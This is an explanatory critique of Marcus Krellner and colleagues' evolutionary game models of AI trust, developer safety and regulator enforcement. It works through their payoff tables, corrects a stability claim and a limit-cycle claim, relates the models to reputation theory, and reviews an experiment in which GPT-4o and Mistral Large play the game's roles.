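# Marcus Krellner's evolutionary game models of AI trust and regulation: a critical assessment

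## What do Krellner and his co-authors claim about AI trust and regulation?

Marcus Krellner is a researcher who uses mathematical models to study how reputation sustains cooperation. Since 2024 he has co-written five papers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In them, he and his co-authors study when companies will spend more to make their AI safe, when regulators will pay to check it, and when users will trust it enough to adopt it. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread through a population as its members copy those who do better. Their main claim is that a penalty for unsafe AI achieves nothing unless regulators have their own incentive to enforce it, and that users can create that incentive by refusing AI whose regulators are lax.

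### Krellner and the five papers

In his doctoral thesis at Teesside University, *Indirect Reciprocity with Private Assessments* (2024), Krellner studied cooperation through reputation when observers disagree about who has earned a good one. His affiliation in the five AI papers is the University of St Andrews, in one case Stirling, and in 2026 the University of Technology Dresden. One of his three doctoral supervisors, The Anh Han of Teesside, is the corresponding author of four of them.

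*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model of users, developers and regulators on which most of the later work rests. A revised version appeared in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2025). *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added journalists and other commentators as a fourth group, and a Royal Society journal accepted the article in April 2026 (Balabanova and colleagues, 2026). *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) put large language models in the three original roles and found them less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removed the regulator and tested whether media coverage alone could promote safe development.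 The most recent paper, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), let users deal with the same developer many times and decide how often to pay for a check.

It is hard to tell how much of this work is Krellner's own. The first paper lists its eleven authors alphabetically, and the first media paper lists its eighteen almost alphabetically, so his place in either list doesn't indicate his contribution. Buscemi and colleagues mark three people as equal first authors and two as equal last authors. The paper by Bashir and colleagues has twenty-four authors, with six marked as equal first and three as equal last. Krellner is in none of these groups. On the paper by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, however, his name comes last, after Han's and out of alphabetical order, a position that by convention in many sciences goes to a senior or supervising author. That paper is also the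 closest to his thesis, which further suggests he had such a role. Still, author order doesn't show who wrote which equation or proposed which policy. The claims are best read as those of a group with a stable core, since eight people, including Krellner and Han, appear on all five papers. Much of the work came out of workshops on "AI Governance Modelling" that Han organised with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

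### Evolutionary game theory

A game, in the mathematical sense, is a table that lists every combination of choices the participants can make and gives each participant a number, the payoff, for each combination. Classical game theory works out what perfectly rational players would do when they face such a table. Evolutionary game theory assumes less about the players. It models large populations whose members each follow some strategy, meet members of the other populations at random and collect payoffs. Now and then a member compares its payoff with that of another member of the same population, such as one developer with another, and tends to copy the other's strategy if the other is doing better. Alalawi and colleagues prefer this method because it does not require fully rational and fully informed agents, who would have to know the whole table and reason about what others will do.

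For populations so large that luck averages out, the standard tool is an equation called the replicator dynamics. Suppose a share x of developers follows strategy A and the rest follow strategy B. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B),

where f_A and f_B are the average payoffs of the two strategies. The sign of the last bracket decides which strategy grows. The factor x(1 − x) sets the pace: copying is fastest when both strategies are common and stops when everyone already does the same thing. If safe developers earn 0.5 less than unsafe ones and make up half the population, their share falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 per unit of time; once they are down to a tenth, the rate is 0.045. A model with three populations has three such equations, and they are linked, because what a developer earns depends on how many users adopt and how many regulators enforce. An equilibrium is a mix at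 which all the shares stop changing. It counts as a stable state only if the populations return to it after a small disturbance.

Small populations need a second tool, since a worse strategy can sometimes spread by luck. Here a member with payoff f_A who meets one with payoff f_B copies that member with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β is the strength of selection. At zero, the chance of copying is 50 per cent whatever the payoffs; at very high values, players always choose the better of the two strategies they compare. Alalawi and colleagues set β at 0.1, which is weak, so a payoff gap of 0.5 raises the chance of copying from 50 to only about 51 per cent. But this small bias accumulates. If one of 100 safe developers whom no regulator checks switches to unsafe development and saves 0.5, the chance that all the others end up copying it is about 4.9 per cent by the group's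 formula. The chance would be 1 per cent if the switch made no difference to payoffs, and it is about 0.03 per cent for a lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones.

Imitation alone would leave a uniform population uniform, so the model adds random changes of strategy. These are so rare that each new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. The populations therefore spend almost all their time in uniform states, where all users share one strategy, as do all developers and all regulators. With two strategies in each of the three populations, there are eight such states, and the calculation gives the long-run share of time spent in each. In the example above, if only the developers could change, the unsafe state would last about 141 times as long as the safe one. According to Bashir and colleagues, we should expect unsafe development if the populations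 spend most of their time in states with unsafe developers. The model measures time in acts of imitation, not months or years, so these shares don't predict when anything will happen.

### The three-population model

Each round of the game brings together one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn at random from populations of 100 each. The user either adopts the AI system or does not, and the model treats adopting and trusting as a single choice. The developer either follows the safety rules or breaks them to save money and time. The regulator either pays to write rules and detect violations, or cuts corners. Regulators have this selfish option because Alalawi and colleagues have in mind governments that delegate enforcement to others, such as private audit firms, which have their own profits to protect.

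A user gains b_U from safe AI and ε × b_U from unsafe AI, where the risk factor ε is at most 1. If ε is 0.2, an unsafe system is worth a fifth as much to the user as a safe one, and if ε is below zero, the unsafe system does net harm. A developer earns b_P for each adoption, pays an extra c_P to build safely, and loses u if a regulator catches it building unsafely. A regulator earns b_R when users adopt, pays c_R to enforce, and pays a further v when it punishes someone. Buscemi and colleagues justify b_R on the grounds that taxes on AI sales may fund regulation, or that governments may spend more on regulation as AI use grows.

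The standard values are b_U = b_P = b_R = 4, c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. The enforcement cost c_R is either low (0.5) or high (5). The table shows the baseline payoffs, with numbers for the low cost.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R − c_R = 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Does not | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3.5 | b_R = 4 |
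| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | ε × b_U = 4ε | b_P − u = 2.5 | b_R − c_R − v = 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Does not | ε × b_U = 4ε | b_P = 4 | b_R = 4 |
| Refuses | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −c_P = −0.5 | −c_R = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Safe | Does not | 0 | −c_P = −0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When users adopt and the regulator enforces, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one 2.5, so enforcement favors safe developers as intended. But punishment does not take an unsafe system off the market, so a user who adopts one gets 4ε whether or not the regulator acts. A safe developer bears the extra cost of safety even when nobody adopts its system. The regulator receives a payoff of 4 from every adoption, including those it did nothing to make safe.

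### Three versions, three results

In the baseline version, which uses the table unchanged, regulators who cut corners always earn more than those who enforce the rules, whatever the other players do. Enforcement therefore disappears, and so does safe development, however severe the punishment is meant to be. Whether users then adopt AI depends on the risk factor. They adopt it if unsafe AI still benefits them overall and avoid it if it does net harm.

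In the second version, the government pays the regulator a reward, b_fo, for catching an unsafe developer whose product users have adopted. With a reward of 2, a regulator facing an unsafe developer earns 5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing. When ε is positive and the reward is large enough, the populations divide their time among three states, all with adoption: safe AI with enforcement, safe AI without it, and unsafe AI with it. Regulators earn the reward only while some developers are unsafe. Once developers become safe, enforcement again brings only a cost, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. In the version for infinite populations, Alalawi and colleagues found that this cycle can continue indefinitely. When ε is negative, none of the rewards they tried led to adoption in the finite populations.

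In the third version, users trust conditionally. A user learns the regulator's reputation before the round and adopts only if it is good. The model assumes that this information is public and correct. The second and fourth rows of the table then give the same payoffs as refusal, so a regulator that fails to enforce loses its income of 4. The reward b_fo remains available but is no longer the only reason to enforce. With the low enforcement cost, the populations now settle mainly on adoption, safe development and enforcement together, at every level of reward and for both positive and negative ε. This result underlies the paper's subtitle, which calls discerning users "vital".

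Conditional trust is not enough when enforcement costs the regulator more than it earns from adoption, as it does at a cost of 5. If unsafe AI does net harm, safety, enforcement and adoption never appear. If unsafe AI is still of some use, enforcement and safe development appear only as part of a cycle, and only when the reward is high. Adoption also falls below the level it would reach with less demanding users, because conditional users turn down systems that would have done them some good. Alalawi and colleagues report this drawback, and the abstracts of both versions of the paper include the proviso that regulation must not cost too much. In the published version, they write that the reward mechanism yields some "safe development", where the preprint had "trustworthy development". The new wording is more accurate, since developers in the model choose only whether to pay for safety.

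### What the authors recommend

Most of the policy advice in the first paper follows from two of these results, that costly enforcement prevents trust and that users need to tell good regulators from bad ones. On cost, Alalawi and colleagues argue that evaluators of advanced AI compete with its developers for computing hardware and skilled staff, and that public bodies and universities are at a disadvantage. They advise governments to build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, and point to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as a model. They would also subsidise organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective, and both measures would in effect lower c_R.

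Krellner and his co-authors want governments to publish information about which regulators' methods are reliable, so that users can work out which systems to trust. Academics and commentators would help to spread this information. They think this requires a register of AI models, because users have to know which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that assessors could follow a scientific practice by registering in advance the tests they plan to run on a model, and later reporting how they dealt with unexpected findings. This would show whether the assessors had really looked for problems.

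In the same discussion, the authors also mention monitoring the size of training runs (the computing jobs that produce a new model), fines for companies whose systems cause serious economic harm, control over computing hardware, and international coordination. Fines correspond to u in the payoff table. The other proposals have no counterpart there, and the authors support them by citing others' work on governance.

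The later papers focus less on the regulator's costs and more on the cost of gathering information. Balabanova and colleagues found that whether commentators inform users well depends largely on the cost of investigating. They conclude that transparency should extend beyond AI systems to the companies that build them and the bodies that oversee them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues claim that media can restrain developers where formal regulation is missing, but they also write that government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances.

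Bashir and colleagues are mainly concerned with how hard it is for users to check an AI system. They recommend anything that makes checking easier, such as standardised documentation, accessible audits, independent evaluations and published reports of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They want users to stay at least partly vigilant, because developers who know that nobody is checking can shift more of the risk onto users. They would combine easier monitoring with credible sanctions, and the penalty for unsafe development must exceed the extra cost of building safely.

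## How far do the chosen payoffs settle the results?

Most of the results behind these recommendations follow from a few subtractions in the payoff table. Only the difference between what two strategies earn matters, so anything a player receives either way cancels out. Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who build safely and z the share of regulators who enforce. In the baseline version the differences are:

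- for a user who adopts instead of refusing: b_U × (y + ε(1 − y));
- for a developer who builds safely instead of unsafely: −c_P + uxz;
- for a regulator who enforces instead of cutting corners: −(c_R + x(1 − y)v).

The last line is negative whatever the other players do. With the standard values and the low enforcement cost, a regulator that enforces loses between 0.5 and 1 per round compared with one that does nothing. Once enforcement has died out, z is zero, and safe development costs the developer c_P with no benefit in return. The user's difference then reduces to ε × b_U, so whether users adopt depends only on the sign of ε.

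The baseline result, that regulators stop enforcing, restates the assumption that they gain nothing by enforcing. The result is still useful, because anyone who proposes an AI regulator has to explain what the regulator would gain from enforcing the rules.

### Rewards and the enforcement cycle

The reward b_fo changes the regulator's payoff difference to −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v). When all developers are safe (y = 1), the second term is zero and only −c_R remains, so enforcement lapses.

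Alalawi and colleagues simulated this version with c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5. If all users trust, developers do better by being safe when the share of regulators who enforce, z, is above one third, because the expected penalty of 1.5z then exceeds 0.5. Regulators do better by enforcing when the share of developers who are safe, y, is below two thirds, because the expected net reward of 1.5(1 − y) then exceeds 0.5. When both populations are mixed, their shares stay constant only if two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce. From any other mix, the populations circle around this point.

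In their preprint, Alalawi and colleagues call this a "stable limit cycle". The term normally means a single loop that attracts the populations from a range of starting points, which would let the model predict how large the swings are. But the standard theory rules this out. As Hofbauer (1996) explained in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, when two populations with two strategies each follow the replicator dynamics, closed loops surround a point of this kind, and none of them attracts the others. Some quantity stays constant along each loop. In this example it is

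y²(1 − y) × z(1 − z)².

The starting point determines which loop the populations follow. If half the developers are safe at the start and a third of regulators enforce, the safe share swings between 50 and 81 per cent indefinitely. If only a tenth are safe at the start, it swings between 10 and 99 per cent. A disturbance moves the populations to another loop, and nothing brings them back. Hofbauer also advised against using the usual numerical solvers for such equations, because they do not preserve the closed loops. He showed that under other imitation rules, populations can settle at the central point or drift out to the edges.

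The average shares over a loop are a more robust result than the loop's size. Both shares end a loop where they began, which is possible only if the payoff differences average zero. The average share of enforcing regulators is therefore c_P/u, and the average share of unsafe developers is c_R/(b_fo − v). Each is a third in the example. Only the first formula contains the penalty u, so doubling the penalty to 3 would cut average enforcement from a third to a sixth and leave the average share of unsafe developers at a third.

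Scholars of law enforcement knew this pattern long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police and reached the conclusion given in his title. In *Oscilliations in the Enforcement of Law*, Andreozzi (2002) analysed such an inspection game using replicator dynamics. He found that oscillations were likely and that violations averaged their Nash equilibrium value, the level at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The reward version of the AI model reproduces both findings once all users trust.

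In small populations the penalty again has some effect. With 100 members in each population, a reward of 2, ε at 0.2 and the group's usual strength of selection, the populations spend about 34 per cent of their time with unsafe developers. Doubling the penalty lowers this to about 27 per cent, because developers who face enforcement switch to safe development sooner.

Larger rewards look more promising, since raising b_fo − v from 1.5 to 3 would halve the average share of unsafe developers. But this depends on regulators and developers adjusting to each other without either moving first. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (2004), Andreozzi studied an inspector who can commit to a policy before potential offenders act, and found that stronger incentives to enforce then increase violations. A similar problem arises with the AI model's payoffs. If regulators could jointly commit to an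 enforcement rate and all users trusted, regulators would earn most by enforcing just under a third of the time. All developers would then stay unsafe, and regulators could keep collecting rewards for the ones they caught.

### A mistaken stability claim

The preprint contains a second error, about AI that does net harm (negative ε). It lists trust with safe developers and idle regulators as a stable state of the reward version when ε is negative and u exceeds c_P. A state's eigenvalues give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink, and a single positive eigenvalue makes the state unstable. For this state, the preprint's own formula gives the developers' eigenvalue as c_P − uz. Without enforcement, z is zero, so the eigenvalue is c_P, which is positive. A developer that abandons safety therefore saves c_P, and others copy it. The preprint correctly classes the same state as unstable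 for positive ε, but ε does not enter this eigenvalue, so the state is unstable for negative ε too.

With the correction, the only stable uniform state when ε is negative is refusal, unsafe development and no enforcement, however large the reward. This agrees with the group's calculations for finite populations, in which no reward led to adoption of harmful AI. Neither error undermines the paper's main claims. Both criticisms concern the March 2024 preprint, which the group had not corrected by August 2025. The journal article is a separate, revised text, and Alalawi and colleagues make the same two central claims in its abstract.

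### What conditional trust adds

When users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, a regulator that cuts corners earns nothing. The regulator's difference becomes

−c_R + b_Rx + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y).

The income b_R cancelled out of the first two versions, because regulators received it whether they enforced or not. Here it largely determines the result. Suppose that all users trust conditionally, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce. A user who starts refusing loses b_U. A developer who turns unsafe saves c_P but loses u, and a regulator who stops enforcing saves c_R but loses b_R. The state is therefore stable exactly when u exceeds c_P and b_R exceeds c_R. The reward for catching unsafe developers and the parameter ε have no effect on this, because there are no unsafe developers to catch and nobody uses unsafe AI.

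This condition explains the contrast between "low" and "high" regulation costs, because the two costs that Alalawi and colleagues tried, 0.5 and 5, lie on either side of the threshold of 4. In an infinite population, the good state would be stable at a cost of 3.9 but not at 4.1. The finding that conditional trust works only if regulation is affordable is correct, where "affordable" means that enforcing costs the regulator less than the income it would lose by being lax.

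At the high cost, a regulator loses 1 per round by enforcing when all developers are safe. When all developers are unsafe, a reward above 1.5 makes enforcement profitable. With such a reward, the cycle returns if unsafe AI still has some value to users. The average share of unsafe developers is then (c_R − b_R)/(b_fo − v), which is two thirds for a reward of 2.

Even at the low cost, non-adoption can last as well as the good state. If no regulator enforces, conditional users adopt nothing and earn the same as users who always refuse, so the payoffs don't make conditional trust spread. Without any reward, a regulator that starts to enforce among unsafe developers incurs a cost of 0.5 and can expect a return of 3.5x, where x is the share of conditional users. Enforcing is therefore a loss unless more than a seventh of users are conditional. An infinite population that starts with fewer conditional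 users than that, and almost no safe developers or enforcing regulators, stays in non-adoption.

The table below lists what can last in each version when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

| Version | Condition | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ε above zero | Adoption of unsafe AI, no enforcement |
| Baseline | ε below zero | Refusal, unsafe development, no enforcement |
| Rewards | ε above zero, b_fo − v below c_R | Adoption of unsafe AI, no enforcement |
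| Rewards | ε above zero, b_fo − v above c_R | No uniform state; developers and regulators cycle |
| Rewards | ε below zero | Refusal, unsafe development, no enforcement |
| Conditional trust | b_R above c_R | Adoption, safe development, enforcement |
| Conditional trust | Share of conditional users below c_R/(b_R + b_fo − v) | No adoption, unsafe development, no enforcement |

The finite populations escape non-adoption by luck. When conditional users and refusers earn the same, a lone conditional user among 100 users has a 1 per cent chance of eventually being copied by everyone else. Once everyone has copied it, a regulator gains by enforcing, developers follow, and the populations almost never leave the good state. Over an unlimited run they therefore spend most of their time there, which is the result Alalawi and colleagues report. This result does not show that a society with lax regulators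 and distrustful users would reach the good state soon. The infinite version is a better guide to that question. In it, regulators have a reason to provide good regulation only once enough users are willing to respond to it.

### Can anyone measure the payoffs?

Only the ratios between payoffs affect the outcome of the replicator equations, since doubling every payoff just doubles the speed of change. The most important ratios for anyone applying the model are the penalty relative to the cost of safety and the regulator's income from adoption relative to the cost of enforcement.

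The penalty looks like the easier of the two to estimate, because laws state maximum fines. If b_P is a developer's sales revenue, the standard values put the cost of safety at 12.5 per cent of revenue and the penalty at 37.5 per cent. The legal maximums are much lower. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, a state law for developers of the most advanced models, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. If safety cost 12.5 per cent of revenue, neither fine would make safety worthwhile, even with perfect enforcement.

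But such a comparison can mislead in both directions. A fine set as a percentage of a large technology group's entire turnover may exceed everything the group earns from one AI model. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, so the company would lose b_P as well as paying the fine. However, enforcing regulators in the model catch every unsafe developer they meet. If they caught only a proportion q, safe development would require qu to exceed c_P, and the standard values would not meet that condition once q fell below one in three. The cost of safety is even harder to estimate, because a round of the game has no fixed length and companies do not separate safety spending from the rest of product development.

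The regulator's income is the weaker assumption, and conditional trust depends on it. Like Buscemi and colleagues, Balabanova and colleagues justify it by citing taxes on AI sales or budgets that grow with adoption, but they name no regulator funded this way. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so politicians set their budgets. These budgets may well grow as AI spreads, but the mechanism works only if a lax regulator loses money because users turn away from the systems it oversees. A scandal could just as easily lead a government to give its regulator more money.

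However, the condition can be met even if most of the regulator's income of 4 is fixed. At the low enforcement cost, only an eighth of the income would have to depend on adoption to cover c_R. A levy on AI sales could provide that much, as could fees from companies that want a respected regulator's approval. This does not show that a government should make its regulator depend on sales of the product it regulates. Users in the model always know when a regulator has cut corners. If they did not, the same levy would reward the regulator for promoting adoption.

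Alalawi and colleagues do not claim to have measured any of this. They defend the model as a "tool for thinking through what assumptions policymakers must make" when they expect a form of regulation to work, and they call for tests against real behaviour. Balabanova and colleagues add that clear data on regulatory mechanisms is lacking, and that AI changes too fast for governments to wait for it. This is a fair defence of the inequalities, because a policymaker can ask whether a regulator would lose more by being lax than it saves without knowing either figure exactly. The defence is weaker for the calculated shares of time, which depend on the particular numbers chosen.

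### Two language models play the same game

Buscemi and colleagues tested the payoffs with language models as the players, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The models received written descriptions of the game. In each game, three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. The researchers varied the reward and used both values of the enforcement cost ε, −0.1 and 0.2. Games lasted either one round or ten.

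Without conditional trust, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt, even where unsafe AI would have benefited them and the evolutionary model usually predicts adoption. Its regulators enforced more often as the reward rose. Mistral Large behaved similarly at the low enforcement cost, but at the high cost it favoured trust, safety and enforcement, which the theory rules out as a lasting outcome. With conditional trust, the two models moved in opposite directions in the one-round games:

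| Enforcement cost | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | Mainly adoption, safety and enforcement | More trust and compliance, as predicted | Refusal, unsafe development, no enforcement |
| High (5) | No lasting safety | More trust and compliance, against the prediction | Refusal, unsafe development, no enforcement |

With conditional trust, GPT-4o became more cooperative at both enforcement costs and Mistral Large became less cooperative at both, so each model matched the theory at one cost and contradicted it at the other. This suggests that they responded more to the description of conditional trust than to the cost of enforcement.

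Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and recovered after a few rounds. The paper is unclear about what conditional trust did in these longer games. Its results section describes Mistral Large as still mostly trusting and compliant, but its discussion concludes that users played by either model would not trust.

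The agreement with theory proved fragile in a further test. Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in one-round games with conditional trust, the low enforcement cost and harmful unsafe AI. The evolutionary model predicts adoption, safe development and enforcement under these conditions, but both language models mostly produced refusal, unsafe development and no enforcement. This included GPT-4o, which had been more trusting without a personality.

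The authors hypothesize that the language models may have absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. The experiment also does not reproduce the process in the theory. The language models choose a move after reading a description, whereas the evolutionary model describes populations that copy their more successful members over many rounds. The experiment cannot show whether the payoffs are realistic either, because the researchers supplied them to the players.

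Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for one-round games with a commentator as a fourth player, so their test does not show whether other models would behave the same way. Developers have since replaced both with much more capable systems. The two models differed so much that their choices are poor evidence of what newer models would do, let alone human regulators.

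## Does conditional trust carry over from reputation theory to AI?

Conditional trust applies an older idea, indirect reciprocity, to regulators. Someone who helps a stranger gets nothing back from that stranger, but others who hear of it are more willing to help that person later. Cooperation can then last in groups too large for the same two people to meet often. In the AI model, a regulator earns a good reputation by enforcing the rules, and users reward it by adopting AI.

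Krellner previously studied how this mechanism fails when people form their own opinions of each other. That failure doesn't occur in the AI model, partly for a good reason and partly because the model leaves things out.

### Why private opinions undermine cooperation

Reputation deters cheats only if people can refuse to help them without losing their own good name. This is easy under public assessment, where everyone shares one opinion of each person. Krellner and Han (2023) explain in *We both think you did wrong* why it is harder under private assessment, where opinions can differ. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. Carol, who likes Bob, now thinks worse of Ann, while Dave, who shares Ann's view of Bob, does not. Their disagreement about Bob has led to a disagreement about Ann. A single mistake can spread in this way until opinions are all bad or close to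 random.

Strict norms, which also disapprove of helping a cheat, are especially vulnerable to disagreement. They fail to sustain cooperation once it arises, according to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025). Krellner concluded in his thesis that more specific rules of judgment do not solve the problem.

The broadest test is in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021), which compares 258 strategies in a game where one player can give up some payoff to give another a larger benefit. All but two of the strategies combine a rule for judging others with a rule for acting on the judgment. Of the other two, one always helps and one never helps. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies could resist invasion by every alternative. Under all 15, it is good for someone in good standing to help a person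 in bad standing, which is bad under strict norms. When players sometimes misjudged others or failed to act as they intended, none of the 15 could resist every alternative, and only the strategy of never helping could.

Cooperation may still survive errors. Perret and colleagues counted a strategy as unstable if any rival earned even slightly more, and they note that such strategies could still be common where selection is weak and luck matters. *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2021) found that some well-known norms still work reasonably well under private assessment, and work better if people "please" observers by acting on the observers' opinions instead of their own. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, still called the question one of the field's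 major open problems.

### Public promises as a remedy

In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) proposed a different solution. Before two players interact, they can publicly promise to cooperate, and the promise counts only if both make it. Observers then approve of those who keep a promise, disapprove of those who break one and ignore everything else. A player who distrusts a partner can decline to promise and refuse to cooperate without damaging their reputation. An observer no longer needs an opinion of the partner to judge the player, so disagreement about the partner cannot cause disagreement about the player.

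In simulations with 100 players and nine strategies, more than 70 per cent of choices were cooperative across almost the whole range in which cooperation was worth its combined costs. But the remedy still needs some shared information, because Krellner and Han assumed that everyone knows, without error, whether two players have made a promise. They say they did not test whether cooperation would survive mistakes about this.

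Alalawi and colleagues assume more in their AI model, where every regulator's reputation is public, correct and free to learn. They write that, in practice, companies and users will need public institutions to form reliable impressions of regulators. Perret and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where errors are frequent. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) models such an institution as a panel of observers that broadcasts one verdict on each person.

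### What if users misjudge regulators?

Nobody judges the users in the AI model, which is a good reply to the worry that the model would collapse under private assessment. A user who refuses AI from a badly regulated market loses no reputation, so the difficulty with Ann, Bob and Carol does not arise. Each mistake about a regulator either loses it one adoption or gives it one it did not deserve, and has no further effect.

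We can work out how much error the model tolerates. Suppose all users trust conditionally, all developers are safe, and each user misjudges the regulator with probability e. An enforcing regulator then earns (1 − e)b_R − c_R on average, and a lax one earns e × b_R from users who wrongly think it reliable. Enforcement pays when

(1 − 2e)b_R > c_R.

With b_R at 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the condition holds for any e below about 0.44, so users' judgments need to be only slightly better than chance. If enforcement costs 3, e must stay below 0.125. Lower enforcement costs therefore make conditional trust more robust to poor information, which is a reason to reduce c_R even where it is already below b_R.

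The reply works only if users judge regulators directly by whether they enforce the rules. In practice, people mostly see outcomes, such as whether a company was fined. A regulator that has fined nobody may be lax, or it may oversee companies that follow the rules. Observers who disagree about the companies will then also disagree about the regulator, which brings back the problem from reputation theory.

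### Users who trust unconditionally

In the conditional version of the model, users either trust conditionally or never adopt AI. This version leaves out users who adopt AI whatever the regulator does, although the two earlier versions include only them and users who never adopt.

In Krellner's joint-commitment model, the most common strategy was to promise only to partners with a good reputation and then keep the promise. Such players sometimes wrongly distrust an honest partner and lose a profitable deal. Naive players, who promise to everyone, avoid this loss. When the benefit from a partner's cooperation was 5.5, a single naive player had a 3.5 per cent chance of taking over a population of careful ones, compared with 1 per cent by luck alone. Fakers, who make promises in order to break them, could then take over the naive population with a probability of about 87 per cent.

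Unconditional users would have a similar effect in the AI model. A lax regulator keeps the income from them, so when developers are safe and nobody makes mistakes, enforcement pays only if

(share of conditional users) × b_R > c_R.

The required share of conditional users is an eighth at an enforcement cost of 0.5 and three quarters at a cost of 3. But while all regulators enforce, conditional users earn no more than unconditional ones, so nothing keeps their share above this threshold. With errors, they earn less than unconditional users. At an error rate of 0.05, a conditional user wrongly refuses one safe system in twenty and loses an average of 0.2 per round.

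Adding unconditional users to the group's calculation for populations of 100 changes its main result, even without errors. With the low enforcement cost, no reward for catching unsafe developers, and ε at 0.2, if users can only adopt conditionally or refuse, the populations spend almost all their time in a state where users adopt AI, developers build it safely and regulators enforce. If users can also adopt unconditionally, the populations spend about 99 per cent of their time with users adopting unsafe AI and regulators not enforcing. Unconditional users replace conditional ones by chance, then regulators stop enforcing and developers stop building safely. Unsafe AI is still worth 0.8 to a user, so no user then gains by becoming more demanding.

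If unsafe AI does net harm (ε at −0.2), users do abandon blind trust, and the share of time spent in the good state recovers to about 45 per cent. The reward for regulators also becomes useful again. With a reward of 2 and ε back at 0.2, developers are unsafe about 23 per cent of the time. The claim that discerning users are vital still holds in this test, but the model does not show that they would remain common.

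Having to pay for information would make this worse. In the basic model of *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (2016), people who use a reputation system without paying for it always do better than those who pay, so the payers disappear and the system cannot be established. AI users who leave the scrutiny of regulators to others have the same advantage.

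### Who would inform the users?

In the media model of Balabanova and colleagues, users get their information from commentators and either follow a commentator's recommendation or never adopt AI. A commentator can investigate at a cost c_I, which guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation brings a reputational reward b_I, and a wrong one carries a cost c_w.

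If all users follow recommendations, an investigator earns b_I − c_I, and a commentator who guesses earns (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w × c_w on average. Investigating is the better choice when

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

Suppose guesses are wrong half the time and a wrong recommendation costs 1. If an investigation costs 5, the reward b_I must exceed 9. If it costs 0.5, any positive reward is enough. When only half of users follow recommendations, the expected gain from investigating instead of guessing halves, so an investigation that costs 5 requires a reward above 19.

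What commentators investigate also matters:

| | Media investigate developers | Media investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt when | The developer is safe | The regulator enforces |
| Developers stay safe if | b_P > c_P | u > c_P |
| Regulators enforce if | Never | b_R > c_R |
| Lasting good outcome | Adoption and safety, no enforcement | Adoption, safety and enforcement |

Both good outcomes also require investigation to be worthwhile. When the media investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing and loses b_P, which deters it as a fine would. Regulators then have no reason to spend money on enforcement. When the media investigate regulators, the model works much like conditional trust with perfect information. If commentators only guess about regulators, the condition for enforcement is (1 − 2p_w)b_R > c_R, as in the example with users who misjudge. At p_w = 0.5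 the left side is zero, so enforcement is never worthwhile for regulators.

Investigating developers appears better in the table because it needs neither a regulator nor a penalty, but the model uses the same cost, c_I, for both kinds of investigation. Testing an advanced AI system takes computing hardware and scarce expertise, while a journalist can learn much about a regulator from its published decisions. If c_I is much higher for developers, commentators may be able to investigate only regulators.

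The fixed error rate p_w is a more serious simplification. When nearly all developers are safe, a commentator who recommends every system without investigating is nearly always right. In the condition above, p_w would then be close to zero, and investigating would no longer be worthwhile. Developers could then start building unsafe systems unnoticed until guesses became unreliable again. This is the same enforcement cycle as in the reward version, with commentators instead of regulators. The model excludes it by holding p_w constant.

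### Trust as checking less often

The 2026 paper by Bashir and colleagues separates trust from adoption. A user who trusts a developer checks its behaviour less often. Each check reduces the user's payoff by m, and a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. The model has no separate regulator, and a developer incurs the penalty u whenever a user adopts its unsafe system.

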